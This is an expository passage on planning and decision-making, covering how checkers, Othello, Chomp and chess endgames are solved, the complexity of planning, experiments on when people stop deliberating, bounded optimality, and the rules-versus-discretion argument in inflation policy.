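| Second explanation | 0.2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8x + 0.8y |

The second expected utility is always 1.6 times the first, so both explanations rank all the tickets in the same order, and no choice among the tickets could show which explanation is correct. Many other pairs of credences and utilities fit too, because an observer can lower the credence in a state and raise the utilities there in the same proportion.

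Evidence about beliefs can distinguish the two explanations. If the grower accepts a forecast that frost has a probability of 0.5, she will keep choosing as before under the first explanation. Under the second, the value of a ticket becomes 2x + 0.5y, so she will now prefer £10 after a frost to £30 without one. An observer who does not know whether she accepted the forecast cannot tell which explanation is right, because a change in her choices could also mean that she now thinks the probability of frost is higher than 0.5. Asking people for their probabilities, as Burlig and colleagues did with the ten beans in Telangana, can help if they report what they believe.

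## Checkers, Othello and chess: known rules, unknown best moves

The rules of chess determine which position follows each legal move and what counts as a win, so anyone who knows them has a perfect world model and a clear goal. Yet nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position, or which first move is best. Checkers was also unsolved until 2007, and Othello until 2023. The solutions followed from rules that were already known, but finding them took an enormous amount of computation.

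Both players in these games see the whole board, which avoids the complications of hidden information. The best move is the one that guarantees the best result whatever the opponent does.

### Backward induction

Backward induction solves a game by working back from its final positions to the start. Chomp, which the mathematician David Gale introduced in 1974, is simple enough to show the whole method. Two players share a rectangular chocolate bar with a poisoned square in the top left corner. They take turns choosing a square and eating it, along with every square below it, to its right, or both. Whoever eats the poisoned square loses.

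Take a bar with two rows of three squares. A position is just the number of squares left in each row.

| Top row | Bottom row | Player to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Loses | Only the poisoned square is left |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | Wins | Can leave 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 1 | Wins | Can leave 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 | Loses | Every safe bite leaves a win for the opponent |
| 2 | 2 | Wins | Can leave 2 and 1 |
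| 3 | 1 | Wins | Can leave 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Loses | Every safe bite leaves a win for the opponent |
| 3 | 3 | Wins | Can leave 3 and 2 |

Alice, who moves first, should eat only the bottom right square. Any other opening lets Bob win.

In general, a player can win from a position if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. If every move leaves the opponent in a won position, the player loses. In games with draws, a player who cannot win but has a move that leaves a drawn position can draw. Counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1 for the player to move, the value of a position s is

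V(s) = max [ −V(s′) ]

where s′ ranges over the positions that one move can reach. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next and wants the opposite result. Otherwise this is the Bellman optimality equation with no chance, no discounting and no reward until the end of the game.

Writers often say that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo used backward induction to analyse chess in 1912. MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess* disputes this and dates the method to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1953.

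The drawback is the number of positions. A 2-by-3 bar has nine, a 10-by-42 bar has nearly 16 billion, and chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ by one estimate.

### Three grades of solution

Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, describes three grades of solution.

| Grade | What the solution provides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The result of perfect play from the start, but no strategy | Hex on large boards |
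| Weak | The result, and a strategy that secures it from the start | Checkers, Othello |
| Strong | The result of perfect play from every position | Awari, Connect Four |

A weak solution must also run on a reasonable amount of computing power. Without this condition, chess would already count as solved. Knowing the rules is enough to write a short program that would eventually find a perfect strategy by backward induction, but it would take far too long to finish.

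### Strategy stealing

An ultra-weak solution can be much easier to find than a strategy. In Chomp, a short argument shows that Alice can always win if the bar has more than one square:

1. Chomp always ends, has no draws and hides nothing from the players. In any such game one player can force a win, by a theorem that Parabola (2024) presents.
2. Suppose Alice starts by eating only the bottom right square. If this wins, she has a winning first move.
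3. If it doesn't win, Bob must have a winning reply. Call the square he picks x.
4. Any bite from a whole bar includes the bottom right square. If Alice had picked x at the start, she would have left exactly the position that Bob's reply leaves.
5. That position is lost for whoever has to move next. So Alice could have won by picking x herself.

Alice therefore has a winning first move in either case. But the argument doesn't show whether that move is the corner square or, if it isn't, how to find x. *Combinatorial Game Complexity* (2015) notes that it is trivial to decide who wins Chomp from the start, but that finding the winning move appears difficult and nobody knows a fast method.

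John Nash used a similar argument for Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then follow that strategy, because an extra piece is never a disadvantage in Hex.

*Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive* (Bodwin and Grossman, 2019) gives an especially clear example of the gap between knowing a game's rules and knowing its best move. The example starts with any two-player game without draws and adds an opening move in which one player, Alice, chooses which side to play. Alice can win the new game because one side of the original has a winning strategy. But to choose correctly she must work out which side that is, which may be as hard as any problem in game theory.

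Since that construction can contain a problem of any difficulty, Bodwin and Grossman also studied narrower classes of games. They proved that finding a winning first move is PSPACE-hard for a class that includes Chomp, which means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method exists for PSPACE-hard problems. The result doesn't show that Chomp itself is hard, because one game in a hard class can still be easy.

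On some Chomp bars, the winning first move is easy to find. On a square bar, Alice picks the square diagonally next to the poisoned one. This leaves an L shape with two equal arms, and she then copies each of Bob's bites on the other arm until only the poisoned square is left for him. Padhi (2026) proves in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* that this opening wins only on square bars.

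Other shapes are less regular. Gale found that every three-row bar with up to 100 columns had exactly one winning first move, and asked whether this was true of all bars. In *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp*, Sheiner (2026) proved it for three-row bars with any number of columns and checked the proof in the Lean proof assistant. The winning bite is in the second row when the bar has 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 11 columns, and in the third row when it has 2, 5, 7, 9 or 12.

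Larger bars can have several winning openings. Ken Thompson found two for the 8 × 10 bar. In August 2026 Padhi, working with Anthropic's Claude, reported three for the 10 × 42 bar: row 5, column 36; row 7, column 30; and row 8, column 26. The strategy-stealing argument had already proved that at least one of the bar's 420 squares was a winning opening, but finding all three took a program that worked through the positions by backward induction.

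### The cost of solving checkers and Othello

A weak solution can ignore most positions. A proof that a player can secure a draw needs only one adequate move for that player in each position that comes up, as long as it covers every reply by the opponent. Alpha-beta search, the standard method for programs that play such games, also skips positions that it doesn't need. Once it finds a reply that refutes a move, it doesn't examine the other replies to that move. If there are b moves in each position, a full search d moves deep examines about bᵈ positions, but alpha-beta needs only about b^(d/2) in the best case. With ten moves per position and a depth of ten, that is about 100,000 positions instead of 10 billion.

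Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. A team at the University of Alberta began trying to solve it in 1989 and, after a pause between 1996 and 2001, proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The team used backward induction to find the result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. It then searched forward from the starting position for lines of play that led into this database, examining roughly 10¹⁴ positions, or about one for every five million in the game. At its peak in 1992, the project used more than 200 processors.

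Much of the progress came from better computers. The database of checkers positions with eight or fewer pieces took seven years to compute the first time, but a month when the team repeated the work in 2001.

Othello is larger, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa first listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, counting mirror images as one. He used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the result of each, and then picked out 2,587 positions whose estimates, if correct, would prove that the whole game is a draw.

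Proving the estimates correct required a much deeper search. Takizawa broke the 2,587 positions down into about 1.5 × 10⁹ later ones, each with 36 empty squares, and used a modified version of Edax on a supercomputer to solve them, searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions. At the speed he reports, a single 3-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years. All 2,587 estimates were correct, so Othello is also a draw.

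Expert players had long expected both results. The computations added a proof, and a strategy that never loses.

### Chess endgames

Chess is still unsolved, but backward induction has solved its endings. Bellman proposed the method for chess in 1965. A program starts from every checkmate possible with a given set of pieces and works backward to find the positions from which a player can force one, until it finds no more. The remaining positions are draws. The resulting database, called a tablebase, gives perfect play for every position it covers.

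The table shows how quickly tablebase size grows with the number of pieces, counting both kings. The sizes are for Syzygy, a widely used set of tablebases.

| Pieces | Positions | Completed | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26 billion | 2013 | 1 GB |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 2013 | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 2018 | 18.4 TB |
| 8 | 38,000 trillion | Unfinished | About 2,000 TB (estimate) |

In 2025 the chess site Lichess began hosting a partial tablebase for positions with eight pieces left, out of the 32 that start a game. It covers only about 1.3 per cent of eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that these include about half of the ones that players reach.

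### Opponents who make mistakes

Takizawa warns that his program is certain to get at least a draw but may still only draw if the opponent makes a losing mistake. The checkers solution has the same limitation. Takizawa proposes the term "semi-strong" for a program that would always find the best move during a game, including after an opponent's error.

Even a strong solution wouldn't give the best move against every opponent. Suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and Alice has three moves:

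- After a quiet move, Bob will certainly draw.
- After a tricky move, Bob can draw with one difficult reply. He finds it 60 per cent of the time and otherwise loses.
- After a trap, Bob can win with one very difficult reply. He finds it 10 per cent of the time and otherwise loses.

Against perfect play, the quiet and tricky moves are equally good and the trap is a blunder. Against Bob, the quiet move is worth 0.5, the tricky move is worth 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, and the trap is worth 0.9, so the trap is Alice's best move.

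To choose it, Alice has to know how Bob plays, but the rules are a perfect model only of the board. They are enough for a player who only wants to guarantee a result, but a player who wants the highest average score also needs an accurate model of the opponent. If Bob finds the winning reply to the trap half the time, the trap is worth only 0.5 and Alice should play the tricky move instead.

### How hard planning is in general

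Fraenkel (2006) argues that the number of possible moves does not explain why chess is hard, because even moderately sized games of nim have more moves than chess and yet are easy to win. In nim, players take turns to remove any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning strategy is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101 in binary), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every column is even and the player who made the move can force a win.

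Fraenkel argues that a similar shortcut for chess is unlikely, partly because he and David Lichtenstein had proved that deciding whether White can force a win on an n × n board is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest of these. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so n × n chess has none either.

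*A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022) outlines the proof. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started with a game in which two players take turns changing the value of a true-or-false variable. Deciding who wins that game was already known to be EXPTIME-complete. They represented the variables with groups of chess pieces and built positions in which White has a forced win exactly when the first player has one in the original game. A fast method for chess would therefore solve the other game too.

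The proof leaves out the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. It also concerns boards of every size, so it doesn't strictly rule out a shortcut for the ordinary 8 × 8 board, but any such shortcut would have to depend on something special about small boards.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved several similar results for these processes, where chance takes the place of an opponent.

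| What the agent observes | Horizon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Finite, or infinite with discounting | P-complete |
| Nothing | Finite | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | Finite | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state | Infinite | Undecidable |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. P-complete problems are the problems in P that probably can't be solved much faster by using many processors at once. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that parallel computers can plan very fast if the agent sees the full state and each action has only one possible result.

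An agent that observes nothing must choose its whole sequence of actions in advance. An agent with partial observations must plan a response to every series of observations it might receive. This second problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory.

The polynomial result for fully observed problems is consistent with the result for chess, because the time is polynomial in the number of states, and the number of positions in n × n chess grows exponentially with the size of the board. Boutilier and colleagues report a similar effect in planning problems that involve no chance. If a list of features describes the states, finding a plan is PSPACE-complete, and the plan can be exponentially long. Working out what to do can therefore be very hard even when the world model is compact and easy to write down.

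The undecidable question is whether some policy achieves more than a given value. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) notes that, when rewards are discounted, finding a nearly optimal policy reduces to a problem with a finite horizon. Boutilier and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they say that finding such a policy is also undecidable.

Suppose each reward is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The rewards after the first 66 steps add at most 0.9⁶⁶/(1 − 0.9), which is less than 0.01. An agent willing to lose 0.01 can ignore them and choose among the finite number of 66-step plans. It can still be impossible to determine whether the best achievable value exceeds a given value, because the two may be equal, and then no approximation can rule out that the best value is slightly higher.

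This makes the problem solvable in principle, but not necessarily in practice. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* reports experiments in which the agent also doesn't know which of several environments it is in, and the longest horizon solved was seven steps.

All these results describe the worst case. Boutilier and colleagues point out that it is often more useful to know how well a method does on the problems people actually face. Chess programs, for example, are far stronger than any human player despite the theorem about n × n boards.

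### Planning during training

A tablebase stores the results of planning completed before the game begins, so a player only has to look up the best move. Learning can do something similar when there are too many positions to store. An agent that knew the exact optimal value of every action could choose the action with the highest value without looking ahead. A neural network can learn to approximate these values, or the best moves themselves, from many examples. The computation then happens mostly during training, and each later decision takes little computation.

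DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, learned by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and gives a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program used the network to guide a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually found better moves than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network made the next searches better, and the process continued for 29 million games.

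By the end of training, the network had learned much of what the search could find, but not all of it. DeepMind measured the difference in Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network was rated 3,055 when playing alone and 5,185 with search. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739, so the newer network needed search to surpass it.

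In 2024 DeepMind tested how well a neural network could play chess without searching ahead during games. The researchers had Stockfish, a leading chess program, evaluate the legal moves in each position from 10 million games, which produced about 15 billion examples. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict the evaluations and then played the move with the highest predicted value. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess.

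Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and it remained the better player. In DeepMind's tournament, the network had a rating of about 2,300 and Stockfish about 2,700, even though Stockfish had only a twentieth of a second per move. The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When it evaluated several moves as almost certain to win, those evaluations gave no basis for choosing the one that made progress, so it could drift from one winning position to another. The researchers used Stockfish to choose the move in some of these positions.

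There is a theoretical reason to doubt that training could always replace search. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that when the agent sees only part of the state, there is most likely no efficient way to carry out an optimal policy, even after unlimited computation in advance. Storing the actions would take too much memory, and computing them during play would take too long. The result covers only exactly optimal policies in the hardest cases, so a trained network can still do very well on many problems.

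The strongest chess programs combine learning with search. Stockfish uses a small, fast network to evaluate the positions that its alpha-beta search reaches, while Leela Chess Zero uses a larger network and a search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. Both play better with more time, but each extra second helps less than the one before. They therefore also need a rule for deciding how long to search.

Chess programs that combine search and learning still don't play perfectly. The seven-piece tablebases include a position in which White can force checkmate in 549 moves if the players ignore the fifty-move rule. No chess program plays this position correctly without looking up the answer.

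## Experiments on when people stop planning

A chess player in a timed game who looks further ahead uses time that she may need for later moves. She knows the rules and wants to win, but whether she should examine another line of play also depends on how valuable that time is to her. Two players with the same model of the game and the same goal can therefore rightly choose different moves if one has more time to think.

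In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", which means they stop looking once they find an option that is good enough. Someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price and take the first offer that reaches it, without trying to work out the best offer they could get. This saves effort, but the seller still has to decide how high to set the price.

The statistician I. J. Good distinguished between what he called Type I and Type II rationality. An agent with Type I rationality maximises expected utility as if thinking took no time or effort. An agent with Type II rationality takes that time and effort into account, so it may stop before it has found the best action. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) reports that Good proposed in 1968 that chess programs could control their search in this way.

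### The value of a computation

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus what the agent loses by computing.

Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is worth either 4 or 12. The agent's world model already determines which, but the agent hasn't done the calculation and considers the two values equally likely. Without calculating, it should take A, since B is worth only 8 on average. If it calculates first, it gets 12 half the time and 10 the other half, an average of 11, which is 1 more than it gets by taking A without calculating.

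| Cost of calculating | Act at once | Calculate first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | Calculate |
| 1.5 | 10 | 9.5 | Act at once |

If calculating B's value reduces the agent's reward by 1.5, the agent should take A without calculating, even if B is in fact worth 12. It then gets 2 less than B would have given it, but calculating would have left it 0.5 worse off on average. If B could only be worth 4 or 9, calculating would have no value, because the agent would take A either way.

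An agent can usually do many calculations, one after another. Hay and colleagues describe this as a Markov decision process in its own right. Each state is the list of results so far, and in each state the agent either does another calculation at cost c or stops and takes the option that looks best. The agent should maximise

E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − cN ]

where N is the number of calculations it does and μᵢ is the expected utility of option i when it stops. Hay and colleagues proved that the best policy does at most G/c calculations on average, where G is the expected gain from learning the value of every option at once. If G is 1 and each calculation costs 0.1, the average is at most ten.

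A simple rule is to continue only while the next calculation, if it were the last, would add at least as much value as it deducts. This rule can stop too early. Suppose A is still worth 10, each calculation deducts 0.2, and B has two parts, each worth 0 or 6 with equal chance, which the agent must calculate separately. If the first part is worth 6, B's expected value rises only to 9. The first calculation alone can't change the choice, so an agent following the rule never makes it. But a quarter of the time both parts are worth 6, and B is worth 12. An agent that calculates the second part only when the first is worth 6 gains 0.5 on average and does 1.5 calculations, which deduct 0.3, so it comes out 0.2 ahead.

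An agent following the best policy can also lose more by deliberating than the decision is worth. Hay and colleagues give the example of one option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. If a success is worth 1, learning the second option's true rate is worth 1/12, or about 0.083. Suppose each simulation of that option lowers the agent's payoff by 0.005. The agent should keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. If the results keep cancelling out, it will have lost 0.09 after 18 simulations, and it should still continue, because that loss doesn't affect the value of the next simulation.

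### Paying to reveal payoffs

Psychologists compared people with the best possible policy in four experiments published in 2022. Because what someone considers while planning is hard to observe, the researchers used a puzzle called Mouselab-MDP, in which people plan by clicking. Each participant moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web. Every position the spider could reach had a hidden value of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points, with each value equally likely. Clicking on a position revealed its value but made the participant wait three seconds. Participants could reveal only positions next to the start or next to one they had already revealed, and they could stop clicking and move at any time.

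The first experiment had 95 participants, who each played 25 rounds and earned one cent for every two points. The researchers calculated the policy that maximised expected points minus the cost of clicking. On average, participants earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. They clicked on a path that currently looked best 81.5 per cent of the time. The best policy did so 75 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the cost of a click, and random clicking did so 52 per cent of the time.

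Participants were more likely to stop when they had found a good path, as a satisficer would. They were also more likely to stop when that path was well ahead of the next best, which makes sense because another click is then less likely to change their choice. But this lead affected them much less than it should have. In a statistical model of stopping, its coefficient was 1.68 for participants and 4.64 for the best policy. The coefficients for the value of the best path were closer, at 0.82 and 0.99.

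In the second experiment, the researchers gave 298 people webs with four separate paths of five steps and changed where the large payoffs could be.

| Location of large payoffs | Best way to search |
|---|---|
| First step of each path | Check the start of every path |
| Any step | Follow the path that looks best so far |
| Last step of each path | Follow one path to its end, then try another |

People changed how they searched depending on where the large payoffs were. When the large payoffs were at the end, each last step held a gain of 20 or a loss of 40, and the other steps held only 1 or −1. Participants clicked past the small losses to reach the end. This is a good way to save clicks, because someone who finds a 20 can stop almost at once.

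The third experiment let 291 people reveal positions in any order. When the payoffs grew larger with each step, participants tended to look at the last step first. When the payoffs were equally large everywhere, they worked forward from the start more than they needed to. They had already revealed the preceding position on 92.4 per cent of clicks, compared with 75.5 per cent for the best policy. This habit reduced their performance only slightly. The fourth experiment found a similar preference among 93 people who looked up hotel prices to plan a cheap road trip.

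These results are good evidence that people look in sensible places and stop at sensible times. They are weaker evidence that people do the right amount of planning, because the researchers couldn't observe how much a three-second wait mattered to each participant and instead estimated it from the clicks. Someone who stopped too soon through carelessness could therefore look like someone who strongly disliked waiting. The puzzle also displayed everything participants had revealed, so they didn't have to remember it, as they would when planning in their heads.

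### Stored values in place of further search

A person planning in a larger problem can't follow every path to its end. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, describe a common solution called "plan-until-habit". The planner works out the rewards for a few steps and then uses a stored estimate, learned from experience, for everything after that. With two steps of planning, the value of a path is

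V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²H(s)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two steps, γ is the discount factor, and H(s) is the stored estimate for the state s that they lead to. A chess player does much the same when she looks three moves ahead and then judges the resulting position by counting the pieces.

Planning another step makes the total more reliable because it gives the stored estimate less weight. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 and γ is 0.9, the total has a standard deviation of 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 after two steps and 0.9³ × 10 = 7.3 after three. For each path, Sezener and colleagues calculate how much this reduction in uncertainty is likely to improve the choice. The planner extends the path with the largest expected improvement if that improvement is worth more than the time planning takes, and otherwise acts. They value this time at the average reward the agent could earn elsewhere.

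The model by Sezener and colleagues predicts that people will plan less as they gain experience. They reason that practice makes the stored estimates more accurate, so further search adds less. This would explain why familiar tasks become habits. In a large experiment on a board game, however, people planned more as they gained experience.

### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of 4 by 9 squares. The first to get four in a row wins. The game is much simpler than chess but still has about 10¹⁶ positions.

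The researchers inferred how far people planned by fitting a computer model to their moves. The model scores a position by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then searches ahead along the moves that look best. It drops unpromising moves and sometimes overlooks a feature, as a person might. Planning depth is the length of the best line of play the model finds. In games between people, the model correctly predicted 41 per cent of the moves left out of the fitting. The researchers also tracked the eye movements of ten people, and where they looked correlated with where the model searched, at 0.54 on average.

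In the main experiment, 30 people played against computer opponents over five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about 0.26 moves per session, or roughly one move between the first session and the last, even though they played faster in later sessions. Their Elo rating rose by 90 points, enough to score about 63 per cent against a player of their original strength. Van Opheusden and colleagues attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer features. Players' judgements of how much each feature mattered became slightly worse, which lowered their rating by about 7 points.

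The researchers found the same increase in depth among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Their judgement of the features started out poorer and improved with practice. By the reasoning behind plan-until-habit, better judgement should have made them search less. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts recognise the important features more quickly, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time. If so, practice reduces both the time each step of search takes and the benefit of that step, and in this game the time saved seems to have mattered more.

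Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but played no better. The fitted model indicates that they also overlooked more features under the longest limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead.

The estimates of four to six moves are probably too high, because the model often continues searching after its choice is settled. When the researchers added a rule that stops the search earlier, the estimates fell, but the increase with practice remained. *Searching for answers* (2023), a commentary on the experiment, relates it to a long debate about whether expertise comes mostly from looking ahead or from recognising patterns. The results are consistent with both if recognising patterns makes looking ahead faster.

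### Thinking time in 12 million chess games

Researchers can use online chess games to measure the downside of thinking longer. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane et al., 2025) analysed more than 12 million games on Lichess. For each position, the researchers used the chess program Stockfish to compare the move it chose after a very shallow search with the move it chose after a much deeper one. They measured the benefit of computation as how much the second move raised the player's chance of winning compared with the first.

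As this benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, players' average thinking time increased by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. The relationship was somewhat stronger among better players. Players also took longer over positions where the obvious move was best but a quick look couldn't establish that. The theory predicts this, because the value of a computation depends on what the player expects it might reveal.

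Russek and colleagues then measured how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down, and calculated how long it was worth thinking in each position. Players' thinking times matched the calculations in general but not in detail. Players should have moved faster as their time ran out, but they were slowest in the middle of their time, perhaps because they had memorised their opening moves. Their speed also varied with the game's time limit, even when the position and the time left were equivalent. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may learn a typical thinking time for each kind of game and reuse it.

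This evidence comes from real games with experienced players, but nobody assigned the positions at random. Positions where thinking helps may also have more plausible moves, and people tend to take longer when they have more options.

### Other puzzles and unpredictable worlds

People also plan further ahead when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, asked people to collect all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. Some of the 90 puzzles could be solved by always going to the nearest gem, while others required planning up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared 65 people's first attempts with the choices of eight computer planners, each looking a fixed number of gems ahead. In each group of puzzles, people's choices best matched those of the planner that looked only as far ahead as the puzzles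 required.

People can save more effort by leaving parts of a plan vague until they need them. Someone packing for a flight doesn't yet have to work out the route from airport security to the gate. In *The Efficiency of Human Cognition Reflects Planned Information Processing*, Ho, Abel and colleagues (2020) built a model that sets how much detail to plan at each point. They used it to predict how long 50 people would wait before their first move in each of 50 mazes. The predicted planning effort explained only 12 per cent of the variation between mazes in average waiting time, but the number of positions examined by a standard search program explained almost none.

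Planning is usually less valuable when the world is unpredictable. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026), participants moved down a triangle of treasure chests, going left or right at each step. A label on each chest showed its points, from 1 to 9. In one experiment, some chests were "mystery" chests with meaningless labels and random points. In another, labels could change before the participant reached them, and in a third, the game sometimes reversed a participant's move. Each experiment had 100 participants, and the researchers told them the probabilities of these random events.

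Participants planned less in all three experiments as randomness increased. When the proportion of mystery chests rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the time before the first move fell by nearly half. Lei and colleagues found in simulations that an agent balancing reward against effort would also give less attention to differences in value as randomness increased.

But people didn't use the probabilities as an expected-utility maximiser would. The models that best matched their choices treated the labels as certain. Participants still favoured higher labels even when every chest was a mystery chest and the labels were useless.

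This shortcut does no harm in the mystery-chest game. If q is the probability that a chest is a mystery, its expected value is (1 − q) times its label plus 5q, so the path with the highest total of labels is still at least as good as any other. In the game that reverses moves, the shortcut can lead to a mistake. Suppose a participant chooses between a left chest worth 5 and a right chest worth 7. The left chest leads to chests worth 9 and 1, and the right chest leads to chests worth 1 and 6. If every move goes as intended, left is better, with a total of 14 against 13. If the game reverses 37.5 per cent of moves, the left chest and its best continuation are worth 5 + 0.625 × 9 + 0.375 × 1 = 11, while the right chest and its best continuation are worth 7 + 0.625 × 6 + 0.375 × 1 = 11.125. A participant could know the exact probability of a reversal and still go left, because accounting for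 it takes more work.

### The regress objection

Deciding whether to think also takes thought. If an agent must calculate a computation's value before doing it, it seems the agent should first decide whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. Even the first step can take too much computation. The spider's web has only 17 positions, but deciding which payoffs to reveal is a problem with more than four billion states. A participant who tried to work out the best clicking policy would have put far more effort into that than into the puzzle.

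One reply is that deciding whether to think can take very little computation. Sezener and colleagues require this decision to take less computation than the thinking it controls, and their rule mostly uses values that the planner already has in memory. People may not even calculate whether to think. Russek and colleagues note that theories of this kind only require people to behave roughly as if they had weighed the benefits and drawbacks. A chess player may simply have learned which positions deserve more time. But one can still ask whether even a rule that takes little effort was worth using in a particular case.

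Bounded optimality avoids the regress by judging the agent's whole program instead of each decision to think. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian define the best program for a given machine and environment as

l∗ = argmax V(l, M, E)

where V(l, M, E) is the expected utility that machine M achieves in environment E when it runs program l. The comparison includes only programs that M can run. Any time the program spends thinking, or deciding whether to think, already affects how well it does.

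Suppose an agent chooses between A and B many times. Calculating B's value takes effort worth 0.5 half the time and 1.5 otherwise, and finding out which amount applies takes additional effort worth k.

| Program | Average result |
|---|---|
| Always take A | 10 |
| Always calculate | 10 |
| Check the cost, then calculate only if it is 0.5 | 10.25 − k |

Checking is best if k is less than 0.25. If k is 0.4, the agent does better by always taking A without checking, even though it will sometimes skip a calculation that was worth doing. The agent doesn't need to decide separately whether to check, because comparing the programs already answers that question. A faster machine might have a lower k, so two agents with the same model and utilities could have different best programs.

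Someone still has to find the best program, and that search also takes computation. But a designer can do it once, before the agent has to act, and the agent can use the result for every decision it makes. Russell and Subramanian show that this is feasible for some kinds of agent, and they discuss how an agent might learn a good program from experience. They also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, for cases where finding the exact best program is too hard. A program meets this standard if, when run on a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on sufficiently hard problems as the best program does on the original machine.

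## Inflation policy: the best decision each year and the best rule

An agent with limited computing power may do better by choosing a whole program than by deciding each time whether to think. Even with unlimited computation and a perfect world model, an agent can do better by choosing a whole policy than by choosing each action separately when other people predict its actions and act on that prediction first.

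The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a government can do badly by always taking the best action in the current situation, even if it knows the size and timing of all its policies' effects and has goals that everyone shares. This is because people base their own decisions on what they expect the government to do. Milton Friedman had already argued for fixed rules in 1948, but his argument depended on governments not knowing enough about the effects of their policies.

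### Three outcomes from one model

Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, developed it further. Workers and firms agree wages and prices in advance, using the inflation rate they expect. If inflation turns out higher, firms find it profitable to produce more, and output rises above its normal level. If people expected the right rate, output is normal, however high inflation is. In a simple version, with x for actual inflation and e for expected inflation,

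output gap = x − e

The output gap is the difference between actual and normal output. Suppose the central bank wants a gap of 2 and no inflation, and tries to minimise

loss = (x − e − 2)² + x²

A central bank can have good reason to want output above normal. Income taxes and unemployment benefits may lead people to work less than is best for society, so everyone could gain if output rose. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the problem arises even in a society of identical households.

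Each year the public forms its expectation and then the bank chooses inflation. By that time e is fixed, and the loss is lowest when

x = 1 + e/2

If the public expects no inflation, the bank should set inflation at 1. The output gap is then also 1, and the loss is (1 − 2)² + 1² = 2. Keeping inflation at zero would give a loss of 4.

But the public knows what the bank wants and can do the same calculation. If people expect inflation of 1, the bank will choose 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it will choose 1.75. Their expectation is correct only if they expect 2, because the bank will then choose 2. Output is then normal and the loss is (0 − 2)² + 2² = 8.

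| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank surprises the public | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The bank keeps a zero-inflation rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The public foresees the bank's yearly choice | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

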